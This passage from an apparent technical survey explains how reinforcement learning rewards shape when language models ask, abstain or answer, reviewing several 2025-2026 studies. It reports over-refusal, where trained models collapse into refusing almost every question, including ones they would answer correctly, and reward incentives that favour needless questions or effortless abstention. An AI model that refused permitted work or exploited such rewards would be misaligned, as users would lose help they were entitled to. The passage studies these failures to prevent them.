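The last agent earns slightly more reward than the second, although its Ask-F1 is lower and a person had to read its 16 useless questions. With four gaps, filling a new one earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question loses 0.1. Another question therefore raises the expected reward if its chance p of filling a new gap satisfies 0.55p > 0.1(1 − p), so p must be above 0.1/0.65, or about 15 per cent. The leading models in the original HiL-Bench test filled gaps with 26 to 57 per cent of their questions, so this reward would encourage most such models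 to ask more.

The reward includes nothing for finishing the task, so an agent that asked four perfect questions and then stopped work would earn the full 2.2. To prevent the agent from learning never to ask, Trinh and colleagues also describe a "gate" that sets the final share to zero if the agent finds no gaps, but this changes nothing because the share of gaps found is already zero in that case. The reward discourages silence because reasonable questions earn more than the 0 that silence earns. A model whose questions filled a new gap less than 15 per cent of the time would still do better by staying silent.

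After training, the models found more of the gaps, a larger share of their questions were useful, and they solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same domain did. With 30 test tasks per domain, one task changes the success rate by 3.3 percentage points, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

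Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning habits specific to databases or software. The improvement in precision supports this, since a model that simply asked more questions would probably have asked worse ones. But every task was missing information, so the experiment can't show whether the model would recognise a complete task and proceed without asking.

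In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to clarify ambiguous requests, such as those for hotel and restaurant bookings. They created about 25,000 conversations in which the agent had to ask something to succeed. The reward had two parts, neither of which depended on completing the booking. One was for following the correct format, a passage of reasoning followed by a question. The other was a language model's score for how relevant, clear, specific and helpful the question was.

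The agents then served a simulated user:

| Method | Bookings completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| RL (SpeakRL) | 46.2% | 5.8 |

Conversations got shorter even though the agent had learned to ask, presumably because an early question prevented later confusion. The comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO) best shows what RL adds. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, without having it make new attempts. Acikgoz and colleagues paired successful conversations with versions in which the agent didn't ask and the task failed. DPO scored within the margin of error of RL, and both scored far above imitation. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from showing the model what happens when it doesn't ask, which doesn't require RL.

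SpeakRL's reward favours asking even more than the HiL-Bench reward does. A reply without a question can earn at most part of the format reward, and a needless question carries no penalty. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce an agent that pesters its users. The test and the training data both came from the training portion of a public set of booking dialogues, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote the conversations, scored the questions and played the user.

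RL doesn't reliably teach an agent how many questions to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) studies conversations in which an agent must work out which object a user means, sometimes by asking two or three questions. In one run with GRPO, an RL method, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end of the run, it answered after a single question in 84 per cent of the conversations that needed more. A model trained by imitation asked the right number in 89 per cent of the two-question cases and 67 per cent of the three-question cases. A model trained with ArCHer, an RL method designed for conversations, did so in 65 and 34 per cent. This may be because an agent with two candidates left will guess right half the time, so RL often rewards it for stopping early.

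### Rewarding abstention

A developer can also reward abstention itself, most simply by giving a fixed reward whenever the model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards can cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, argue that the reward should instead depend on the question. Their method, AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning), trains agents that search Wikipedia for answers requiring several facts. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. For abstention, they first estimate p, the chance that an earlier version of the model, trained without abstention, gets the question right. The base reward for abstaining is then

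1 − p^γ

where γ is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1, and p counts as at least 0.05. With γ = 1, the base reward is simply one minus the chance of success. If p is 0.4, abstaining earns 0.6 and answering earns 0.4 on average, so the agent does better to abstain. With γ = 0.2, abstaining earns only 0.17, so it does better to answer. Zhang and colleagues added this setting because abstaining takes much less effort than searching, and models tend to drift towards it.

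A second adjustment responds to that drift. The estimates of p imply an expected abstention rate for each batch of questions. When the agent abstains more often than expected, the reward for abstaining moves towards −1, and when it abstains less often, the reward moves towards 1. Suppose the expected rate is 30 per cent and the actual rate is 60 per cent. The actual rate is three sevenths of the way from 30 to 100 per cent, so the reward moves the same fraction of the way from 0.17 to −1, reaching −0.33. Abstaining then scores worse than a wrong answer until the rate comes down. In practice, the method smooths these changes so that one unusual batch has little effect.

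Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 5,000 questions, with an additional reward for citing the right documents. Some runs started from the original model and others from a version that had first learned to search by supervised fine-tuning. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the cost per 100 questions if an error costs four times as much as an abstention (R = 4):

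| Starting model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Cost at R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 49.0% | 198 |
| Original | Fixed at 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100 |
| Original | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 29.5% | 143 |
| Fine-tuned | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 176 |
| Fine-tuned | Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 14.1% | 99 |
| Fine-tuned | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 131 |

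AWA-RL's clearest advantage is stability. When training started from the original model, a fixed reward of just 0.05 made the agent refuse almost everything, whereas AWA-RL settled at a moderate refusal rate within 20 to 30 steps. AWA-RL also produced far fewer wrong answers while losing few right ones.

Whether that exchange is good depends on the cost of errors. At R = 4, handing over every question would cost 100 units, which is less than the cost for either AWA-RL agent in the table. The fine-tuned model with a fixed reward of 0.6 does slightly better than handing over every question.

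Zhang and colleagues prefer γ = 0.2 because it maximises their own measure, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on answered ones. At their best agent's score (0.585), answering a question raises this measure if the agent has more than a 29 per cent chance of being right. That threshold suits a user for whom an error is only about 1.4 times as bad as an abstention, but a hospital would need a very different setting.

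The reward for abstaining also depends on how often an earlier model got the question right, even when a wrong answer would do the same harm. With γ = 0.2, and before any adjustment for drift, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question the earlier model got right 5 per cent of the time, but only 0.02 on one it got right 90 per cent of the time. Suppose a fruitless search leaves the agent with a 30 per cent chance of being right on either question. To maximise its expected reward, it should abstain on the hard question and answer the easy one. Varying the reward this way may help keep training stable, but it departs from the rule that minimises harm.

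The same experiments applied Shi and colleagues' remedy, adding unanswerable questions, to search agents, where it worked less predictably. When training started from the original model, making 10 per cent of the questions unanswerable led the agent to abstain on 6 per cent of the answerable test questions. Raising the share to 30 per cent led it to abstain on 52 per cent and cut right answers from 47 to 31 per cent. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the agent abstained only 1.8 per cent of the time, even with a 30 per cent share.

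### The same data, with imitation and with RL

These experiments mostly change the data or reward along with the training method. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, include a cleaner comparison. They took training data that labels questions by how much the model's own sampled answers disagree in meaning, and used it once for supervised fine-tuning and once for GRPO. Both versions trained on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, where the reliability score combines answering the questions the original model got right with abstaining on those it got wrong:

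| Test questions | Right before training | Right after SFT | Right after RL | Reliability, SFT | Reliability, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pararel (in training) | 48.8% | 45.9% | 35.1% | 76.6 | 73.9 |
| TriviaQA (new) | 68.4% | 24.0% | 47.3% | 47.7 | 65.0 |
| Natural Questions (new) | 37.1% | 9.4% | 13.0% | 40.0 | 49.5 |
| Science exams (new) | 65.3% | 9.2% | 46.4% | 31.0 | 57.0 |

Imitation did slightly better than RL on familiar material but much worse on the new sets, mainly because the imitation-trained model stopped answering questions it could have got right. RL also scored higher than imitation on all three new sets with a second model, Qwen2.5-7B. RL reduced the loss of right answers but didn't eliminate it. On Natural Questions, the RL-trained Llama gave only about a third as many right answers as before.

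An and Xu's method, FISCORE, rewards the model for judging each answer separately. The model samples ten answers to a question and says "sure" or "unsure" after each. "Sure" earns the reward if at least five of the ten answers have the same meaning, and "unsure" earns it otherwise. A separate reward for accuracy discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer ten times. On TriviaQA, FISCORE raised Llama's accuracy to 61.7 per cent and its reliability to 70.8. However, the confidence reward still depends on agreement, and Steyvers and colleagues' results show that agreement can badly overstate accuracy.

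### Stopping partway through an answer

A long chain of reasoning gives a model many chances to see that it is failing. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, treat abstention as an action the model can take after any token. Abstaining earns a fixed reward r, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. RL theory defines the value of a situation as the average reward to expect from it. Here, that is just the probability V of ending with a right answer, given the question and the reasoning so far. The rule is

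stop and abstain when V < r

The model applies the usual threshold for a fixed abstention reward, but checks it at every token instead of once.

Although the theory comes from RL, Davidov and colleagues leave the language model unchanged. They let it finish many problems, record its internal activations at each point, and train a small classifier called a probe to predict from them whether the final answer will be right. A developer can then change the threshold without retraining, as with the external thresholds that Farzaneh and Simeone use.

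If V is known exactly, the rule provably earns at least as much on average as never abstaining, or as deciding just once, before the reasoning starts, whether to abstain. It is provably the best possible rule only when the underlying model is itself optimal. With an ordinary model, it can stop too soon, because it compares stopping now with carrying on to the end and leaves out the option of carrying on for a while and stopping later. In the flight example, where the chance of a window seat is 60 per cent, a rule with r = 0.75 would abstain at once, although searching first is better.

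The rule still worked well on mathematics. Davidov and colleagues set the threshold to produce a chosen abstention rate and compared their rule with methods that decide whether to abstain before the reasoning starts or at one fixed point during it. Phi-3-mini got 16 per cent of olympiad problems right when it answered all of them. When it abstained on 90 per cent, it got 64 per cent of the rest right, compared with 34 per cent under the best alternative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 43 to 91 per cent with the rule, and to 75 per cent with the best alternative.

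To reach those high accuracies, the models give up on some problems they would have solved. Out of 100 olympiad problems, Phi-3-mini would answer ten, get about six right, and give up on roughly ten others that it would have solved. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics, where both models were already right almost 90 per cent of the time. A probe trained on one set of problems worked nearly as well on the other, which suggests that it detects something more general than the topic. However, both sets were mathematics, where abandoning a problem partway does none of the damage that abandoning a booking can.

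### Does finishing more tasks mean making better decisions?

RL usually improves an agent's success rate on long tasks. For deferral, it also matters whether RL improves the agent's choice at each step, since one bad step may be irreversible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared it with the original model in two settings where they could score individual actions. In FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling through the ice, they calculated the exact value of every move. In a multi-turn programming task, they scored each version of the code by the share of tests it passed. They collected situations from both models' attempts, sampled 16 actions from each model in every situation, and compared the models' average scores.

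The trained model acted better than the original model in only 42.8 per cent of FrozenLake situations and 46.8 per cent of programming situations, and its average score was slightly lower. On the programming task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

The gains came largely from recovering after mistakes. When Zhu and colleagues inserted a wrong action just before a choice, the trained model made the better choice in 65.7 per cent of FrozenLake situations and 67.3 per cent of programming ones. It then completed 51.3 per cent of the FrozenLake tasks, compared with 38.6 per cent for the original model. The trained model was also weaker early in a task and stronger later.

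Recovery takes time, so the advantage disappeared when the agent had few turns. This table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts:

| Task and model | A quarter of the usual turns | All the usual turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, original | 30.3% | 61.6% |
| FrozenLake, ordinary RL | 28.7% | 72.4% |
| FrozenLake, BudgetMix | 37.6% | 73.5% |
| Programming, original | 34.0% | 48.3% |
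| Programming, ordinary RL | 29.2% | 59.0% |
| Programming, BudgetMix | 38.1% | 61.2% |

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix, keeps the reward the same but varies the number of turns allowed during training, from a tenth of the usual limit to the full limit. It also tells the agent how many turns remain. With few turns, an early mistake is more likely to ruin the attempt, so the agent has more reason to choose carefully. Under BudgetMix, single-step quality stayed level or rose slightly during training.

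None of these agents could defer, so the study doesn't measure how RL changes that choice. It does show that a higher success rate is poor evidence of better judgement before an irreversible step. An agent that has learned to fix its mistakes can rewrite faulty code but can't get back a seat that someone else has taken. A tight limit on turns is also an imperfect substitute for irreversible actions, because asking a person uses a turn, so the limit could discourage asking.

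Scoring each step is a more direct remedy. In FrozenLake, rewarding moves by their exact value largely removed the weakness under tight limits. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar benefit for agents that answer before gathering enough evidence. Rewarding only the final result helped little, while rewarding agents for stating accurate beliefs at each turn did better in all nine settings, by 18.1 per cent on average. That method compares the agent's beliefs with the exact probabilities, which a developer can calculate in a designed game but rarely in ordinary work. Training on HiL-Bench could reward each question only because annotators had listed every gap in advance. For a real booking, a developer would have to find out afterwards whether the question or handoff had been worthwhile.

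## Why can a penalty for wrong answers teach a model to refuse everything?

One search agent described above earned a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining and ended up refusing almost every question. Che and colleagues explain how RL can lead to this result even when refusing everything is far from optimal. They study the scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. In their main experiments k is 4.5, so under Chow's rule the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 82 per cent.

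RL improves a model's policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. The gradient gives this direction and how steeply the reward rises along it. Where the gradient is close to zero, the model hardly learns, even if a different policy would earn much more reward.

### How the pull towards answering disappears

Che and colleagues describe the decision to answer as a gate. For each question, the model produces a number v and answers with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)). It answers 88 per cent of the time when v is 2, 50 per cent when v is 0, and 0.1 per cent when v is −6.9.

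If the model has a chance q of being right, an answer earns m = q − k(1 − q) points on average. The expected reward is P × m, and a small increase in v changes it at the rate

P(1 − P) × m

The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is 50 per cent and almost zero when P is close to 0 or 100 per cent, so the reward has very little effect on a model that answers once in a thousand attempts.

Researchers already knew that reward gradients fade in this way. Che and colleagues' new result is about the KL anchor, which should stop the model from drifting so far from where it started. If v started at v₀ and the anchor has weight β, it pulls v back with a force of

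β × P(1 − P) × (v₀ − v)

The distance v₀ − v grows as the model drifts, but the same factor P(1 − P) multiplies it and shrinks much faster. Suppose a model gets a question right 95 per cent of the time, began by answering it 88 per cent of the time, and has an anchor weight of 0.01. With k = 4.5, an answer earns 0.725 points on average, and the two forces are as follows:

| Probability of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the anchor |
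|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1% | 0.0007 | 0.00009 |
| 0.001% | 0.000007 | 0.000001 |

Both forces still favour answering, but they have become too weak to have much effect.

The anchor's total penalty is also limited. If this model refuses every question, its divergence from its starting behaviour is only 2.1, which subtracts 0.02 points per question at a weight of 0.01. One wrong answer subtracts 4.5 points. In a model based on public benchmark results, Che and colleagues calculate that the anchor weight would have to exceed 0.116 before the original behaviour scored better than refusing everything, and they give the typical range as 0.001 to 0.05.

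An entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading probability across its possible responses, fades in the same way. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would work better, because that penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero, but developers don't normally use this version.

### When the collapse happens

In the example above, both forces push towards answering, so something else must have lowered v. Che and colleagues trace the drop to other questions in the training set. They identify three conditions for the collapse, and removing any one prevents it in the class of models they analyse.

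A penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to refuse everything only if answering everything loses points on average, which happens when the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. Suppose 80 per cent of the training questions are hard and the model gets 25 per cent of them right, while the rest are easy and it gets 95 per cent right. With a penalty of k = 4.5, answering a hard question loses 3.13 points on average and answering an easy one gains 0.73, so answering everything loses an average of 2.36 points per question.

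The questions must also share what Che and colleagues call a bounded readout. If every question had its own v, training would raise it for the easy questions and lower it for the hard ones, much as Chow's rule requires. But a language model uses the same parameters to produce v for every question, so lowering it for hard questions tends to lower it for easy ones. In this example, the hard questions' total push on a shared v is about 17 times as strong as the easy questions'. "Bounded" means that the signal distinguishing easy questions from hard ones has a limited range, like a confidence between 0 and 1, so a large enough shared drop can stop the model from answering even the easiest question.

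Finally, abstaining must be a discrete action with its own probability, so that training can push the probability of answering towards zero.

Heavier penalties for errors make the first condition easier to meet. If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral (R = 20), the threshold is 95 per cent, so answering everything loses points unless the agent already succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time. The collapse is therefore a particular risk in applications where good deferral matters most.

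The training curve can make this failure look like successful learning. In the example, the average reward rises from −2.36 towards 0 as the model stops answering. Che and colleagues prove that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so after 1,000 steps it is about a tenth of what it was after 100. But a model that answered only the easy questions would earn about +0.15 per question, so a reward that levels off just below zero is a warning sign. A developer can check for the problem by tracking how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

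According to the theory, the model can recover as it slowly learns to separate the questions worth answering from the rest. But the time this takes grows exponentially with how sharply the model must separate them.

### How GRPO erases the size of the penalty

GRPO adds a different problem, because it divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Take eight attempts at one question, of which seven abstain and one answers. If the answer is wrong and k is 4.5, the rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros. The average is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer's advantage is (−4.5 + 0.56)/1.49 = −2.65. Changing the penalty makes no difference:

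| The one answer | Average reward | Standard deviation | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (+1) | 0.13 | 0.33 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, k = 1 | −0.13 | 0.33 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, k = 4.5 | −0.56 | 1.49 | −2.65 |
| Wrong, k = 9 | −1.13 | 2.98 | −2.65 |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the increase. When answers are this rare, a right answer encourages answering as strongly as a wrong one discourages it. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50 per cent, whatever k is. For example, if the model gets a question right 70 per cent of the time and k is 4.5, GRPO pushes it to answer even though each answer loses 0.65 points on average.

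He and colleagues found that the same division removes the penalty's effect in groups with right and wrong answers but no abstentions. When a group contains abstentions and several answers, the penalty still has an effect, and training switches between favouring abstention and favouring answering at the intended 82 per cent.

For questions between 50 and 82 per cent, GRPO therefore discourages answering when answers are common and encourages it when they are rare. Che and colleagues show that a model with a separate v for each question would settle at an answer rate of roughly one over the group size.

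Leaving out the division, as He and colleagues do, preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the collapse. Another common technique, which discards groups in which every attempt earns the same reward and samples new ones, doesn't solve the problem either. Che and colleagues prove that it leaves the average effect of the reward per generated attempt unchanged. The model drifts faster per training step, but each step needs many more attempts. When a model answers 0.1 per cent of the time, for example, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight contain only abstentions and are discarded.

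### Tests on language models

Che and colleagues first trained only a four-parameter gate, using a signal from an otherwise unchanged Qwen2.5-1.5B. This let them calculate the training forces exactly. Once answers were rare enough, GRPO had the same effect whether the penalty was 1, 4 or 9. When they increased the group size from 64 to 256, the answer rate at which GRPO's behaviour changed fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

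They then trained the whole model on short factual questions, 80 per cent hard and 20 per cent easy, much like the mix in the example above. The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read its exact probability of answering. They used an RL method without GRPO's division, so the erased penalty could not have caused a collapse.

The table shows the median probability of answering on a separate set of easy questions, 500 of them for the smaller model:

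| Run | Start | Step 10 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, full reward | 1.000 | 0.008 or less | 0.00002 or less |
| 1.5B, no reward from hard questions | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 7B, full reward | About 0.56 | Near 0 | 1.0 |
| 7B, no reward from hard questions | About 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The smaller model collapsed in all three runs, but when the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. They tested each question with 256 forced answers at several points in training. In every run, they could be confident that accuracy stayed above the 82 per cent threshold on at least 432 of the 500 questions.

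In control runs, Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept those questions' KL penalty and the same random choices. The model continued to answer the easy questions, so its refusals to answer them in the main runs must have spread from the hard ones. At the end of the main runs, the reward gradient on a fixed set of test questions was zero and the anchor's gradient was below 0.000000001, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

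The 7-billion-parameter model answered less often from the start. When it had the option to abstain, it answered only 51 per cent of the questions it could answer, yet it still collapsed within ten steps. Its median probability of answering then stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before recovering between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median returned to 1.0 but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many easy questions. This fits the prediction of a late recovery, but a single run can't show how long recovery usually takes.

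In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar collapse when they trained a small neural network to find its way through mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, retreating to a safe square earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Every maze had a solution, but within a few training steps the network always went to the safe square. This happened both with GRPO and with a method that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

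With the second method, every reward of 0.3 or more for the safe square caused a collapse. At 0.1, the network almost stopped using the square. At 0.2, it kept some success, but this soon levelled off. The network could learn a useful policy when the reward for the safe square was below the network's current success rate. This matches Che and colleagues' first condition, because always trying for the goal then earns more than always retreating.

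The search agent's collapse is harder to explain this way. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, attempting every question earns more reward than abstaining as long as more than 5 per cent of attempts succeed, and a comparable agent was right 49 per cent of the time at the end of training. Either the search agent's success rate was below 5 per cent early in training, or something else contributed to the collapse.

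### Training a confidence report instead

Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports its confidence c, and the developer applies the threshold only once the model is in use. The training reward is

2 × correct + 1 − (correct − c)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. A wrong answer earns 0.19 with 90 per cent confidence but 0.96 with 20 per cent confidence.

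If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward pushes the model's confidence c towards q with a force of 2(q − c). This force depends only on how far c is from q, so it doesn't weaken when the model rarely answers. Every attempt also includes both an answer and a confidence to learn from.

If the bonus for a right answer is too small, training could make a model less accurate. With no bonus, a model that is right 30 per cent of the time and reports 30 per cent confidence earns 0.79 on average, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence earns 1. A bonus of 1 raises the first model's average to 1.09 and leaves the second's at 1, but an always-wrong model still gains almost nothing from its first small improvement in accuracy. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a bonus above 1 and use 2, which raises the first model's average to 1.39.

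They tested this on the same mix of questions, with a threshold of 82 per cent. In three runs with the smaller model, coverage rose from 47 per cent to between 78 and 81 per cent, accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the average Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with a 7B model reached 98 per cent coverage, 94 per cent accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

These results show that coverage and accuracy can improve together without a collapse. But a more accurate model should answer more questions anyway, so the rise in coverage doesn't only reflect better judgement about when to answer. The confidence also came from a probe of the model's internal state, not from anything the model wrote. Che and colleagues found that the probe was the main limitation in the smaller model, which still withheld answers it would usually have got right.

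Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model to write its confidence. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), uses the same kind of reward but with a bonus of 1. They prove that the average reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its true chance of being right. The proof requires a penalty with a limit, such as the Brier score, because an unlimited penalty, such as a logarithmic one, can give a wrong answer with zero confidence a higher average reward than an uncertain attempt.

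Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL anchor, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. In some questions they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs. The right half of the table gives averages for six other question sets, and a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy (new sets) | Calibration error (new sets) | Discrimination (new sets) |
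|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR made the model's stated confidence much more useful with almost no loss of accuracy, and some of the benefit carried over to new questions. This is encouraging for Che and colleagues' remedy, since they did not test written confidence. The result also shows that a bonus of 1 can work in practice, at least for a model that starts with reasonable accuracy. But RLCR's calibration error on new questions was no smaller than after Steyvers and colleagues' fine-tuning, so decisions near the threshold would still often be wrong.

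Che and colleagues tested language models from one family, Qwen2.5, on short factual questions that they mixed to meet the conditions for collapse. The models had to choose between answering and refusing in their first token, whereas a model normally reasons first and can refuse in its own words.

For an agent, "always answer" would mean always choosing an action during training. This is safe in a simulator, where the agent can cancel a pretend flight and learn whether that was the right choice. With real bookings, the developer would have to judge the agent's proposed actions without carrying them out.

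### Keeping abstention as an action

Arora and colleagues take a different approach, called GracefulRL, which keeps the fallback as an action but changes what training maximises. If p_S is the probability of success, p_E the probability of an error and c a caution setting between 0 and 1, the objective is

(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. If p_S falls from 10 to 1 per cent, the same absolute increase in p_S counts ten times as much, which offsets the shrinking gradient. In practice, the successful attempts in a group share a fixed amount of credit, so a lone success gets nearly all of it. However, a group in which every attempt falls back still provides no signal. Generating more attempts per task improved the results, especially at high caution settings.

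This objective doesn't reproduce Chow's rule exactly. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, a model that maximizes the objective always tries when q is at least c, and otherwise tries with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With c = 0.8 and a 50 per cent chance of success, it would try 40 per cent of the time, but under Chow's rule it would never try.

Arora and colleagues trained a single model for five levels of caution, which the user selects with a sentence in the prompt. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent of attempts and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. With base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, GracefulRL achieved more successes and fewer errors than RLCR with a threshold. It also increased success and reduced errors in the game Minesweeper, where moves are irreversible.

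So abstention can remain an action if the objective keeps the signal from fading, and this may even work better than having the model report its confidence. But RLCR uses a bonus of 1, so the comparison doesn't test the exact reward that Che and colleagues recommend.

### Why some models did not collapse

Other researchers have used a penalty for wrong answers successfully. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with GRPO and rewards of +1, 0 and −1 for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. They used CRAG, a set of factual questions, either with web pages that might contain the answer or without them. The binary version gives −1 for abstentions as well as errors. The abstention rates follow from the other two columns:

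| Model and setting | Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with web pages | Prompt only | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| | Binary reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| | TruthRL | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without web pages | Prompt only | 30.6% | 21.3% | 48.1% |
| | Binary reward | 35.3% | 0.2% | 64.5% |
| | TruthRL | 24.9% | 66.4% | 8.7% |

When Llama was given web pages to draw on, TruthRL more than halved its errors and increased its right answers. Llama didn't become generally reluctant to answer, since it abstained on only 2.7 per cent of school mathematics problems and got 84.6 per cent right. But if each abstention counts as 1 penalty point and each error as 4, the trained Llama gets 102 points per 100 questions with web pages, slightly more than the 100 it would get by abstaining on every question.

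*TIAR* starts from the same rewards but adjusts the advantage of abstaining after GRPO's division. It adds 1 − 2p, where p is the share of right answers among the attempts that gave one. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, p is one sixth, so the advantage of abstaining rises from 0.71 to 1.37. The method scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of 31 question sets, barely more than half, after a single training run of 20 steps on 656 questions. The adjustment has no effect when every attempt abstains, so it could not fix a model that already refuses every question.

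Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. Both methods set the penalty to 1, which already puts the intended threshold at 50 per cent, so GRPO erases nothing. The collapse also happens only if answering every question loses points, which may not be the case when questions are carefully chosen or come with useful documents.

This explanation fits Llama with web pages. The version trained with the binary reward answered nearly everything and got 60 per cent right, so answering everything earned points. But it doesn't fit Qwen without web pages, which got only 35 per cent right when it answered nearly everything. Qwen met the first condition for collapse if the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, yet it still gave most of the right answers it had given before training. This may be because these models reason before they decide whether to abstain, which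 Che and colleagues did not test.

TruthRL collapsed in one of Wei and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the language model that graded the answers with simple rules, the trained model abstained on about 96 per cent of questions and got none right. They attribute this to the rules missing partly correct answers and other subtleties. The result also fits Che and colleagues' first condition, because a grader that marks right answers as wrong can make answering look worse than abstaining.

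Evidence also conflicts on whether developers can control how often a model abstains by adjusting the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the abstention rate rose steadily, from 15 to 24 to 34 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* also reports direct control. By contrast, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found an abrupt change when it varied the reward in TruthRL. At −1, the same reward as for a wrong answer, the models answered almost everything. At −0.9, the share of questions they answered fell sharply, and raising the reward further had little consistent effect.

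In theory, raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 should raise the threshold only from 0 to 5 per cent. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the jump. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one abstains, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is −0.9 or 0. A small difference in reward can therefore have the same effect as a large one, so a developer needs to measure the trained model's threshold rather than infer it from the reward.

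## How are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined?

SFT and RL have different weaknesses, so developers combine them. They can use SFT first and then RL, train on both signals at once, or alternate between collecting scored attempts and fine-tuning on the best ones.

### Why RL needs a warm start

An action that never appears in a sampled attempt never earns a reward, so RL can't make it more probable. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so it also needs them to differ. If a model defers once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight contain a deferral. If it defers 10 per cent of the time, 57 per cent of groups contain both a deferral and something else. A warm start, which is a short round of SFT on examples that include deferrals, can raise the rate enough for RL to be effective.

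A warm start can also push the model too far towards one action. If the examples leave the model deferring 99 per cent of the time, only 8 per cent of groups contain any other action, and the model starts RL where Che and colleagues found that the reward has almost no effect. The examples should therefore leave both acting and deferring reasonably common.

SFT can also raise the model's success rate, which makes acting worth more during RL. This may be why a fixed reward for abstaining made Zhang and colleagues' search agent refuse almost everything when RL started from the original model, but not when it started from a fine-tuned one. The developer can also measure the KL penalty from the fine-tuned model instead of the original one, so that it discourages RL from undoing the deferrals SFT taught.

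### SFT first, then RL: when to commit to a diagnosis

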